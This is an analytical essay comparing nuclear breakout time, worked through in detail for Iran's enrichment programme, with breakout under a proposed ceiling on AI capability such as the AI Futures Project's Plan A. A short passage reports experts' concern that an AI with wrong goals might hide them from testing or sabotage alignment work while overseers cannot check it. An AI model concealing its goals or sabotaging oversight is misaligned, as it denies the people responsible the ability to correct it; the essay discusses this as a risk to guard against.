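# Breakout time under a ceiling on AI capability, and what nuclear latency teaches about it

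## Nuclear latency and the idea of a ceiling on AI capability

A capability ceiling is an agreed level of ability that no AI system may exceed. Some proposals would set it at roughly the level of top human experts and hold it there while researchers work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Developers under such a ceiling would stop just short of superhuman AI but keep most of what they need to go further. Diplomats and weapons analysts have dealt with a similar situation for decades, because some countries could build nuclear weapons but have not. Both cases raise the questions of how long each party would need to cross the line if it decided to, and how many parties are that close.

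### Latency, hedging and breakout

Nuclear latency is the ability to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly without having done so, and countries have it to different degrees. A research reactor and a good physics faculty give a country a little. Countries with a lot are called threshold states, and they can usually enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil are examples. Calling a country a threshold state is not an accusation, because a government can reach the threshold by running an ordinary civilian power programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five member states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, doesn't forbid this. Hedging means deliberately keeping the option to build weapons without building them. It is hard to tell a hedger from a country that only wants nuclear power, because both run the same kind of centrifuges.

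The centrifuges matter so much because the bottleneck is usually fissile material rather than bomb design. Fissile material can sustain a chain reaction fast enough to explode, but it doesn't occur naturally in usable form. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Most power reactors run on 3 to 5%, and weapon designers want about 90%. Enrichment raises that share, today mostly by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which separates out the lighter atoms a little more. The other route is plutonium, which forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Reprocessing means dissolving the highly radioactive spent fuel and extracting the plutonium chemically. Either way, a country needs large, specialised plants that take years to build. Design is easier. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in 1945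 without ever having tested one, and the Manhattan Project spent more than four fifths of its money on the sites that made the material, compared with about 4% on the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Breakout time is how long an actor would need, after deciding to break out, to get from its permitted position to the capability that counts as a completed breakout. A breakout time means very little until someone specifies that capability. In nuclear usage, it is normally enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. When a senior US defence official said in 2023 that Iran was about twelve days away, the official meant twelve days from having that much uranium, and a working weapon would have taken longer.

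Breakout time also depends on whether the actor breaks out openly or covertly. In an open breakout, the actor leaves or violates the limits in plain view and uses everything it lawfully holds, while in a covert one it uses only what it can hide from inspectors, so it will normally be slower. A slower breakout isn't necessarily safer for everyone else, because other governments can respond only during the warning time, the part of the breakout time that remains after they detect the breakout. If an open breakout takes six months and inspectors detect it on the first day, governments have six months to respond. They have the same six months if a covert breakout takes three years and someone discovers it after two and a half, but no warning time if nobody discovers it.

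### What goes into a frontier AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training one takes a great many specialised chips, in data centres that can use the output of a whole power plant. The chips run the unfinished model on an enormous body of data (text, computer code, problems with checkable answers) and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called the model weights, to improve its answers. The total arithmetic involved is called the training computation. Once training ends, anyone who copies the weights has the model, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did.

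Developers also need algorithms, the recipes for building and training a model. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less computation. It weakens any limit on chips, because a fixed stock of them becomes more useful every year. Developers also need skilled staff, who know which of the many plausible ideas work at full scale. The role of these staff is changing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI already writes huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though it has not fully automated their research. If it did, AI systems would be designing, training and testing their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A very fast run of this process is called an intelligence explosion.

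Chips are the AI ingredient that governments can most easily control. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. But a capability ceiling limits what the finished system can do, so a developer may own any number of chips and employ anyone it likes, as long as its models stay under the agreed level. Similarly, a threshold state may own centrifuges as long as it doesn't make a bomb.

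The limit for AI is less clear than the 90% enrichment line for uranium. In the same Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo defines superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. The systems he would permit under a ceiling are already faster and cheaper than people and about as good as top experts at nearly everything, so the ceiling would hold back a further margin of quality across all tasks. Real systems are also uneven. Kokotajlo allowed that Claude Fable, Anthropic's model of that summer, might beat the best humans at some kinds of task while falling well short at others. "Human level" is therefore a range, and developers can argue about where its upper limit lies.

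### Why stop at about human level

The case for putting the ceiling there, rather than setting it much lower or having none, starts from doubt that people can solve alignment unaided in the time available. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough. He finds it plausible that a billion AI systems with the ability of human researchers could solve it in a few years if they thought a hundred times as fast and were honestly trying to help. An AI much weaker than a human expert can't contribute on that scale.

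The reason not to go on to a superintelligence, which could do the research even faster, is that nobody would be in a position to check its work. Alexander argues from continuity that an AI at the level of a human genius is close enough to present systems that the techniques which mostly work on them might mostly work on it too, and that human oversight still has a chance if they don't. Neither holds for a system far beyond its overseers. Alexander concedes that there is a bootstrapping problem even at the human level. The first expert-level systems may not be fully aligned, so people would have to get useful work out of AIs they don't yet trust in order to make AIs they can trust. The argument needs a range of capability in which systems can help but can't yet get away with sabotage. Nobody has shown whether such a range exists or how wide it is.

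The other half of the case is that safety work may take years, even though companies fix faults in their models every month. Kokotajlo's main answer to Rodriguez and Cox was that some failures stay hidden. A capable AI with the wrong goals may realise that it has them and hide them until concealment no longer matters, in which case testing would not quickly reveal the problem. Researchers may also have to stop several times as capability increases and start again with a different design, and safe versions of a system may take longer to train. These are decent reasons to think three months is too short, but they don't prove that a decade is right, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim that they do.

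### Plan A

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who led the work. The group's earlier and well-known *AI 2027* was a year-by-year forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* has the same form, but it recommends policies that its authors do not expect governments to adopt, and predicts only the effects those policies would have. It assumes that the American government makes good choices, while every other government pursues its own interests, including by trying to cheat. Kokotajlo's team told Rodriguez and Cox that something like Plan A has a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cited about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

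Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. Larsen is not a neutral judge, but *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, by a reader who had disliked *AI 2027*, reaches the same conclusion.

In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the US and China strike a deal in 2029. China agrees partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world halts new training runs while negotiators work out the rest of the deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side can monitor.

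Training then resumes under total research transparency. Companies must publish their algorithms and let others see their research, so that governments can object to dangerous research before it goes far. Kokotajlo described this in Axios' *First look* as transparency about "everything but the model weights", which stay closed.

From the early 2030s, both countries raise the ceiling together at the same rate, and the resulting systems are available to everyone in the world. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at a level called top-expert-dominating AI. Very large numbers of these systems then work on alignment and on most other things. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that they have aligned systems, governments hand some ultimate powers to those systems, and development continues to superintelligence.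 If alignment is still unsolved by then, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

Alexander gives several reasons for raising the ceiling instead of freezing AI where it is, mostly about breakout. Treaties decay. The START agreements on US and Russian nuclear arsenals held for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. A covert project with hidden chips also gets further the longer it runs. And chips and algorithms keep improving, so a system that now takes a city-sized data centre to train may one day need only the hardware of a university department, and inspectors could then not hope to find every violator. On this view, a ceiling becomes less effective over time, and those maintaining it should get what they want from it within a decade or two.

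*AI 2040 Plan A* treats the full stop, which it calls Plan S, as a serious alternative. A passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that Plan S is better if the deal is stable and more capable AI does little for safety research early on. The plan leans against Plan S on the grounds that even a well-run stop could plausibly collapse within about a decade. That judgement is as much about politics as about AI, and the nuclear record is directly relevant to it.

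Critics commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement focused instead on the published algorithms. One contributor to the project preferred to limit the supply of chips and let algorithms advance, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter wanted to restrict the research itself, fearing that someone will publish a method so efficient that modest hardware is enough for superhuman AI. A good reply to the second commenter is that if both governments had inspectors in each other's laboratories when such a method was found, both would have it, and either could use it in secret.

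Kokotajlo has since reconsidered the order of these steps, and told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation should probably come before the deal with China. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a November 2026 follow-up by two of the co-authors, proposes a narrower measure: companies would disclose how they divide their computing capacity. In its example, research aimed at greater capabilities takes 66% of a company's capacity without restrictions and 20% under the scheme. Such a limit slows the approach to a ceiling but does not set the ceiling's level.

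Plan A would deliberately bring many actors up to the ceiling. Kokotajlo lists the spread of AI as one of the plan's four principles, since a monopoly on expert-level systems would give a handful of people enormous power, and in the scenario dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Another principle is that progress should be reversible. But computing capacity keeps growing while the ceiling holds, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal then broke down, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing capacity. This is an overhang, meaning unused potential that builds up under a limit and that someone could release quickly when the limit ends. To address it, Plan A would have the new data centres destroyed if the deal fails, and their sites are chosen with that in mind.

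The step from the ceiling to superintelligence may be short. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage that puts only two months between top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence on the scenario's default path, where nobody slows down. The group behind the scenario gives this as a reason to keep the weights closed, since a covert project that obtained sufficiently capable models could probably move very quickly. Yet Alexander reports that the group estimates a covert project with a small hidden share of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The two estimates have different starting points and endpoints, and they assume very different amounts of computing capacity.

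## How breakout time was worked out for Iran

A country's breakout time for enriched uranium is the amount of enrichment work it still has to do divided by the amount it can do per month or year.

Breakout time is usually measured up to the point when Iran would have enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, but analysts disagree on how much that is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, uses a "significant quantity", defined as highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. JINSA (2022), a Washington security think tank, uses 20 kg at 90%, which by itself shortens the estimate by more than a quarter.

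### Separative work

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called feed, and separates it into a richer product and a poorer remainder, called tails. Physicists measure the effort this takes in separative work units, or SWU. In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), the Princeton physicist Rob Goldston defines separative work as the number of centrifuges, times how long they run, times the separative power of each. A thousand centrifuges, each rated at 1 SWU a year, do 1,000 SWU in a year.

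Enriching natural uranium to produce one significant quantity takes about 5,000 SWU, according to Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). Iran then had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, each doing up to 1 SWU a year. At that rate, 5,000 SWU would take 0.56 years, or between six and seven months. But Iran also had several tonnes of uranium already enriched to 3.5%, and by starting from that stock it could have finished in about three months.

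Most of the work comes early because enrichment mainly means removing uranium-238, the heavier isotope, which makes up almost all of natural uranium. One kilogram of uranium-235 comes mixed into about 140 kg of natural uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, the same kilogram is in 27 kg of material, at 20% in 5 kg, at 60% in 1.7 kg and at 90% in 1.1 kg. A plant has to remove about 135 kg to reach 20%, but only a little over half a kilogram to go from 60% to 90%. The work isn't exactly proportional to the weight removed, and real plants lose some uranium-235 in the tails, but the proportions are about right. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) estimates that about nine tenths of the work is already done at 20% enrichment.

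The exact amount follows from a few equations, which the newsletter Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* (2026) explains for general readers. Call the masses of feed, product and tails F, P and T, and the fraction of uranium-235 in each x_F, x_P and x_T. No material disappears, so F = P + T, and the same holds for the uranium-235 alone: F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T. The work is then

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x)).

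### A worked example

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Suppose Iran had fed all of it back into its centrifuges and accepted the waste of leaving the tails 20% enriched. By the mass equations, Iran would have ended up with 252 kg of product at 90% and 189 kg of tails. The enrichment would have required 443 + 157 − 36 = 564 SWU.

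Goldston also calculates that 564 SWU of work remained, and estimates that Iran had already done about 55,330 SWU to make the stockpile, or 99% of the total. The product would contain about 227 kg of uranium-235, enough for nine bombs at 25 kg each, so the remaining work was about 63 SWU per bomb.

Goldston calculates from IAEA data that one cascade (a linked group) of 175 of Iran's newer IR-6 centrifuges did 912 SWU a year. Dividing the 63 SWU needed for the first bomb's worth by 912 gives 0.069 years, or 25 days. Two cascades would halve that. A single cascade starting from natural uranium would need 5,000 SWU, which would take about five and a half years at the same rate.

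Other analysts get different answers from nearly the same facts. Iran Watch, a site run by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, calculated in 2025 that 560.5 SWU would yield only five bombs' worth from Iran's 60% uranium, although it assumed less uranium per bomb than Goldston did. It took "up to 60%" to mean 54% in practice, and it assumed that Iran would strip the tails down to 0.3%. That saves uranium but takes a lot more work, and a country in a hurry with uranium to spare might well not do it. Neither set of assumptions is wrong, but a figure based on one can't be used in a calculation based on the other. Earlier estimates differed too. In 2015 Heinonen got three months for about 9,000 centrifuges, while the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gave 1.6.

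### How the 2015 deal reached a year

Before an interim deal in November 2013, Iran had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. It also had enough uranium at lower enrichment levels for about six more bombs, and was running over 10,000 centrifuges. The usual estimate of its breakout time was two to three months. Iran, the United States, five other powers and the European Union then negotiated the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 2015, which restricted every quantity in the calculation. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran could not enrich above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of uranium gas at that level for 15 years, and could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for 10 years.

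By the simplest arithmetic, 5,060 centrifuges doing 1 SWU a year each would need almost exactly a year to do 5,000 SWU. A more careful calculation also counts the permitted stock, which shortens the time, and the centrifuges Iran would add once it had decided to build a bomb. Strategic Simplicity does this month by month. Iran starts with 300 kg of uranium at 3.67% and 5,000 SWU a year of capacity, and adds two cascades of old centrifuges each month. One bomb needs about 1,000 kg of the 3.67% material. Each kilogram takes 4.7 SWU to make, so Iran produces about 90 kg in the first month and slightly more each month after that, reaching 1,000 kg at the end of the seventh. Enriching that to 90% takes another 1,000 SWU, or just under two months if Iran could rearrange its whole plant instantly. The total is then nine months, or closer to a year with the time needed to rearrange the plant, though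 Strategic Simplicity admits to some hand-waving at this last step.

The limits depended on one another. If Iran had been free to keep 1,000 kg of uranium at 3.67%, it could have skipped the first seven months. The cap on enrichment level prevented it from storing a small amount of 20% material with most of the enrichment work already done. Removing centrifuges from the halls helped even when Iran kept them in storage, because reinstalling them is slow. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* notes that Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the next, and that centrifuges tend to break spectacularly when crews rush the installation.

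American negotiators wanted a breakout time of one year to give other governments enough warning. Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet divides breakout time into detection time and action time. If Iran did not hide its work, inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did hide it, laboratories would need at least two months to analyse samples from the plant, and repeat samples and arguments with Tehran would take at least another month. Heinonen thought governments would then have only three or four months left, which he considered extremely short. He also conceded that neither part can be estimated precisely, so the choice of twelve months looks more like a diplomatic judgement than a calculation.

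Heinonen doubted the official estimate of one year. In March 2015, when press reports suggested that Iran would keep about 6,500 centrifuges, he estimated a breakout time of seven to eight months, even with a much smaller stock of enriched uranium. The final deal was stricter than the reported terms, and it provided a year of warning for about a decade. A better objection concerned the later years. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stated that restrictions on advanced centrifuges would keep Iran's total capacity level in years 11 to 13. But the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington group that specialises in these estimates, had seen Iran's confidential enrichment plan and calculated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13.

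### From a year to twelve days

Iran never reached those later years under the deal. The Trump administration withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put its breakout time at about twelve months. In May 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits one at a time. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, put its breakout time at 3.8 months by late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Iran had shortened the time without enriching much beyond the old 3.67% cap. In June 2020 it was enriching to 4.5%, but it held 1,088 kg of uranium, more than enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

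Iran then installed thousands of advanced centrifuges and began enriching to 60%, which cut breakout time from months to days. In September 2023, the Institute for Science and International Security calculated that 40 kg of the 60% material was enough for a breakout in twelve days (Algemeiner, *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*, 2023). The estimate had fallen even though Iran had recently slowed its production of highly enriched uranium and diluted some of its stock. From February 2021, the IAEA could also no longer monitor the factories that made centrifuges, so it could count the centrifuges in the declared halls but not those Iran might have put elsewhere.

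By May 2025 Iran was running about 18,000 centrifuges at three plants. Israel attacked on 13 June, the United States soon joined, and over twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged all three. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, Reuters, 2026) reports that the attackers argued Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon, while the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. These could both be true, because breakout time measures how close a country is to being able to produce a weapon, not whether it has a programme to build one.

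### The position at the end of 2026

The strikes sharply reduced Iran's known capacity but probably did not destroy the uranium it had already enriched. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment that between 265 and 287 kg of the 60% uranium may remain buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 kg at the Fordow plant and the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy equipment if it could get into the tunnels.

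A second war began on 28 February 2026. A preliminary deal in June called for Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). By late July American forces were striking Iran again. In November Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country under any deal (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

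Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. The IAEA has also never been inside a further enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency told member states that it did not know exactly where this plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. A few days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, which also found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move towards a weapon. On 5 December, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the United States knows where the enriched uranium is, but i24NEWS's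 *CIA chief* (2026) also reports that the IAEA cannot verify the stockpile's location, size or composition. American intelligence may well be that good, but outsiders cannot use it to calculate breakout time.

The division no longer gives a single answer, because analysts don't know how much stored work Iran can recover or how many centrifuges it has left. Iran Watch calculated times for a secret plant under a range of assumptions, this time for enriching enough uranium for five bombs. Its figures are minimum enrichment times and exclude the time needed to build the plant and install the machines.

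| Starting material | 1,044 centrifuges | 3,132 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at up to 60% | 45 days | 15 days |
| Uranium at up to 5% | 1 year 3½ months | 5 months |
| Natural uranium | 4 years 2½ months | 1 year 4 months |

Tripling the size of the plant makes breakout three times as fast, but starting from uranium enriched to 60% instead of natural uranium makes it more than thirty times as fast. This is a strong reason to care more about the missing cylinders than about the missing centrifuges.

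A new deal would have trouble restoring the one-year breakout time Iran had under the JCPOA. Strategic Simplicity reran its calculation with the pace Iran reached in 2025, about six new cascades a month of centrifuges six times as productive as the old ones. At that pace, Iran adds more capacity each month than the JCPOA allowed it in total. The JCPOA's limits would now give a breakout time of only four to five months, and a deal that left Iran with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium would give six or seven. These estimates assume that Iran still has the machines or can make them quickly, which may be wrong after two rounds of bombing. But negotiators can't set limits below zero or undo what Iranian engineers have learned about installing centrifuges quickly.

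### What the estimate leaves out

Once it had a bomb's worth of uranium gas, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, fit it into an explosive assembly and, for a useful weapon, put that on a missile. The IAEA allows one to three weeks for making the metal components. Estimates for the whole job are much longer and vary widely. Former American officials have suggested about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 said Iran was six months from having the uranium and two years from having a bomb. Adding these figures to the breakout time can mislead, because engineers can develop the other components while the centrifuges run, or years earlier. Iran did some of this work between 1999 and 2003. If everything else were ready, the uranium would be the last part finished. The 2025 strikes damaged the facilities for making uranium metal and killed several senior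 scientists, so turning the gas into a weapon would probably take longer now.

The standard estimate is also for an open breakout at declared plants, but the American intelligence community has long thought that Iran would more probably use secret ones. Before the JCPOA, FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that the one-year figure depended on the assumption that Iran had no hidden stock of centrifuges, and that there was little sign Washington would demand inspections strict enough to check. The concern has grown since monitoring of Iran's centrifuge factories ended. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran made 10% more advanced centrifuges after February 2021 than it installed at declared sites, it would have over 1,300 spare. A plant with 1,500 centrifuges would fit on an ice hockey rink.

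The JCPOA partly addressed the risk of a secret enrichment plant, through its cap on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium as much as through inspections. A small hidden plant is dangerous mainly when it can start from enriched uranium. With little of that to divert, Iran would have to start close to natural uranium. A plant small enough to hide would then need years to make enough material for a bomb, which would give inspectors and spies more time to find it.

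Breakout estimates also depend on how many bombs they count. The Arms Control Association argues that a one-bomb estimate makes the danger look closer than it is, because a government is unlikely to risk war for a single untested weapon. That was a good argument in 2020, when the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* concluded that Iran could not dash to an arsenal of five warheads in any practical length of time, but it is weaker now. With 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a single cascade could produce enough material for nine bombs in 225 days, and nine cascades could do it in 25. Goldston points out that one successful test, with material for eight more weapons in reserve, would be a formidable deterrent.

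### Critics of the measure

Some critics think breakout time is the wrong thing to watch. The Arms Control Association argues that it measures capacity, not intent, and that every country has a breakout time. Iran's fell from twelve months to between three and six in about a year, but Iran announced its breaches to the IAEA in advance and kept them reversible. The State Department judged in 2020 that Iran had not decided to build a weapon, and the Association interpreted the breaches as pressure for sanctions relief. On this view, a government that looks only at breakout time may mistake bargaining for an attempt to build a bomb. It may also come to believe that it must attack before that time runs out, which would only delay the programme and could persuade the country that it needs a bomb. Since the Association published this argument in 2020, two military campaigns have slowed Iran's programme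 without eliminating it, and have left inspectors knowing much less about it. It is not yet clear whether the attacks have also made Iranian leaders want a bomb more.

The reply is that capacity sets a minimum on how long a breakout takes, whatever the country's leaders intend. Leaders can change their minds in an afternoon, and foreign governments may misread them, but installing 10,000 centrifuges takes much longer. A long breakout time therefore protects other governments if they misjudge intent. The Association accepts much of this. It calls limits on breakout time a critical benefit of the JCPOA, and wants them combined with diplomacy that gives Iran less reason to build a weapon.

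JINSA estimates that the United States and its partners might struggle to detect and respond to a dash once breakout time falls to about two months. Iran's estimated breakout time was far below that in 2023, yet Iran did not dash for a bomb in the nearly two years before the first strikes. This supports the critics' view that a short breakout time doesn't predict a breakout. But Heinonen had allowed up to two weeks for inspectors to notice even an unconcealed violation, so with a breakout time of twelve days, Iran could have finished before they noticed.

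## What an AI developer at the ceiling holds, compared with a threshold state

Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time because inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges. An AI developer at the ceiling also has some physical assets that inspectors could measure, but its other assets are very different.

| Asset | Can outsiders count it? | Can the owner copy it? | Can the owner hide it? | Can outsiders remove or destroy it? |
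|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Yes, at declared sites | Only by making more centrifuges | Yes, if the plant is small | Yes, though underground halls are difficult |
| Chips and data centres | Large sites yes, scattered chips poorly | Only by getting more from a few suppliers | Small clusters yes, the largest sites no | Yes |
| Enriched uranium | Yes, by weighing and sampling | No | Yes, in small cylinders | Yes, by shipping it out or diluting it; bombs may only bury it |
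| Model weights | No | Yes, almost free | Yes, on a pocket-sized drive | Only by finding every copy |
| Bomb designs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Algorithms and training code | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear engineers | Roughly | No, training takes years | With difficulty | Partly, by hiring them away or killing them |
| AI researchers | Roughly | No, training takes years | With difficulty | Partly, in the same ways |
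| AI systems that do research | Only through the chips they run on | Yes, up to the limit of the chips | Wherever the owner can hide chips | By taking away the chips |

Chips are the closest counterpart to centrifuges. Both are machines that do the work, and they are harder to get than the knowledge of how to use them. Model weights are the closest counterpart to enriched uranium, because both store the results of work the machines have already done.

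### How many chips there are and who has them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates the total for each type of chip by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures the capacity of AI chips roughly as SWU per year measures the capacity of centrifuges, but it is based on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

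By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world will have about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with about 40 million running. These figures are rough, since most of Epoch's sales estimates have ranges that span a factor of two. But capacity is certainly growing fast. Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

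Most of this capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but it relies more on weaker ones.

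Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. But owning chips is different from using them to build frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Google's AI laboratory gets only part of what Google owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

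| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five used about 6.1 million, less than 40% of what was running. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their capacity in 2026, based on outside forecasts of their electricity supply. That would give OpenAI about 7 million.

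Iran owns its centrifuges, but a developer that rents its chips depends on suppliers who can turn them off. In an open breakout, OpenAI would need Microsoft, Oracle and its other suppliers to cooperate, or at least not to interfere. A government that wanted to stop the breakout could ask those suppliers to cut OpenAI off. That gives the government an advantage it lacks in the nuclear case, unless it is the one breaking out.

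### Finding the chips that already exist

Very large data centres are easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents and that its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts. Researchers outside government can follow the construction of such sites through satellite images and public permits, the method described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. But on 31 March 2026 the sites in Epoch AI's database accounted for only 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents then running, according to its *Largest AI Data Center*. Public sources had located about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. Governments could locate more by demanding sales records from chip makers and cloud companies.

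China is the hardest case and, for a treaty with the US, the most important one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and describes estimating the total either by adding up every chip that China could have obtained by any route or by working backwards from what its companies need to train and run their models. Smuggling makes the first method difficult. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the evidence is indirect and comes from trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds this mismatch consistent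 with smuggling on that scale. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

In June 2025, the IAEA reported its estimate of Iran's 60% enriched uranium to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. The high estimate of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low one. The first inventory under an AI ceiling would therefore be much less reliable than the one inspectors had in Iran, and a state could leave chips out of its declaration without contradicting any existing record.

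Electricity use limits how many chips an actor could hide. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At the same efficiency, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 85 megawatts before cooling, as much as about 67,000 American homes. A site with 10,000 would draw 8.5 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. A secret enrichment plant is easier to hide than either because it is small and uses little power.

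Large data centres are also easier to destroy than Iran's plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Small hidden clusters, like small hidden centrifuge plants, are protected because attackers don't know where they are.

### The supply chain as a point of control

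Governments have a much better chance of controlling new chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan then package almost all advanced AI chips, joining the processor to its memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, identifies three scarce inputs for AI chips: advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs that carry the processors), high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Suppliers of all three had far more orders than they could fill in 2026, and some customers offered double the normal price. In such a market, a buyer would struggle to secretly order a million chips, because the order would leave other customers short.

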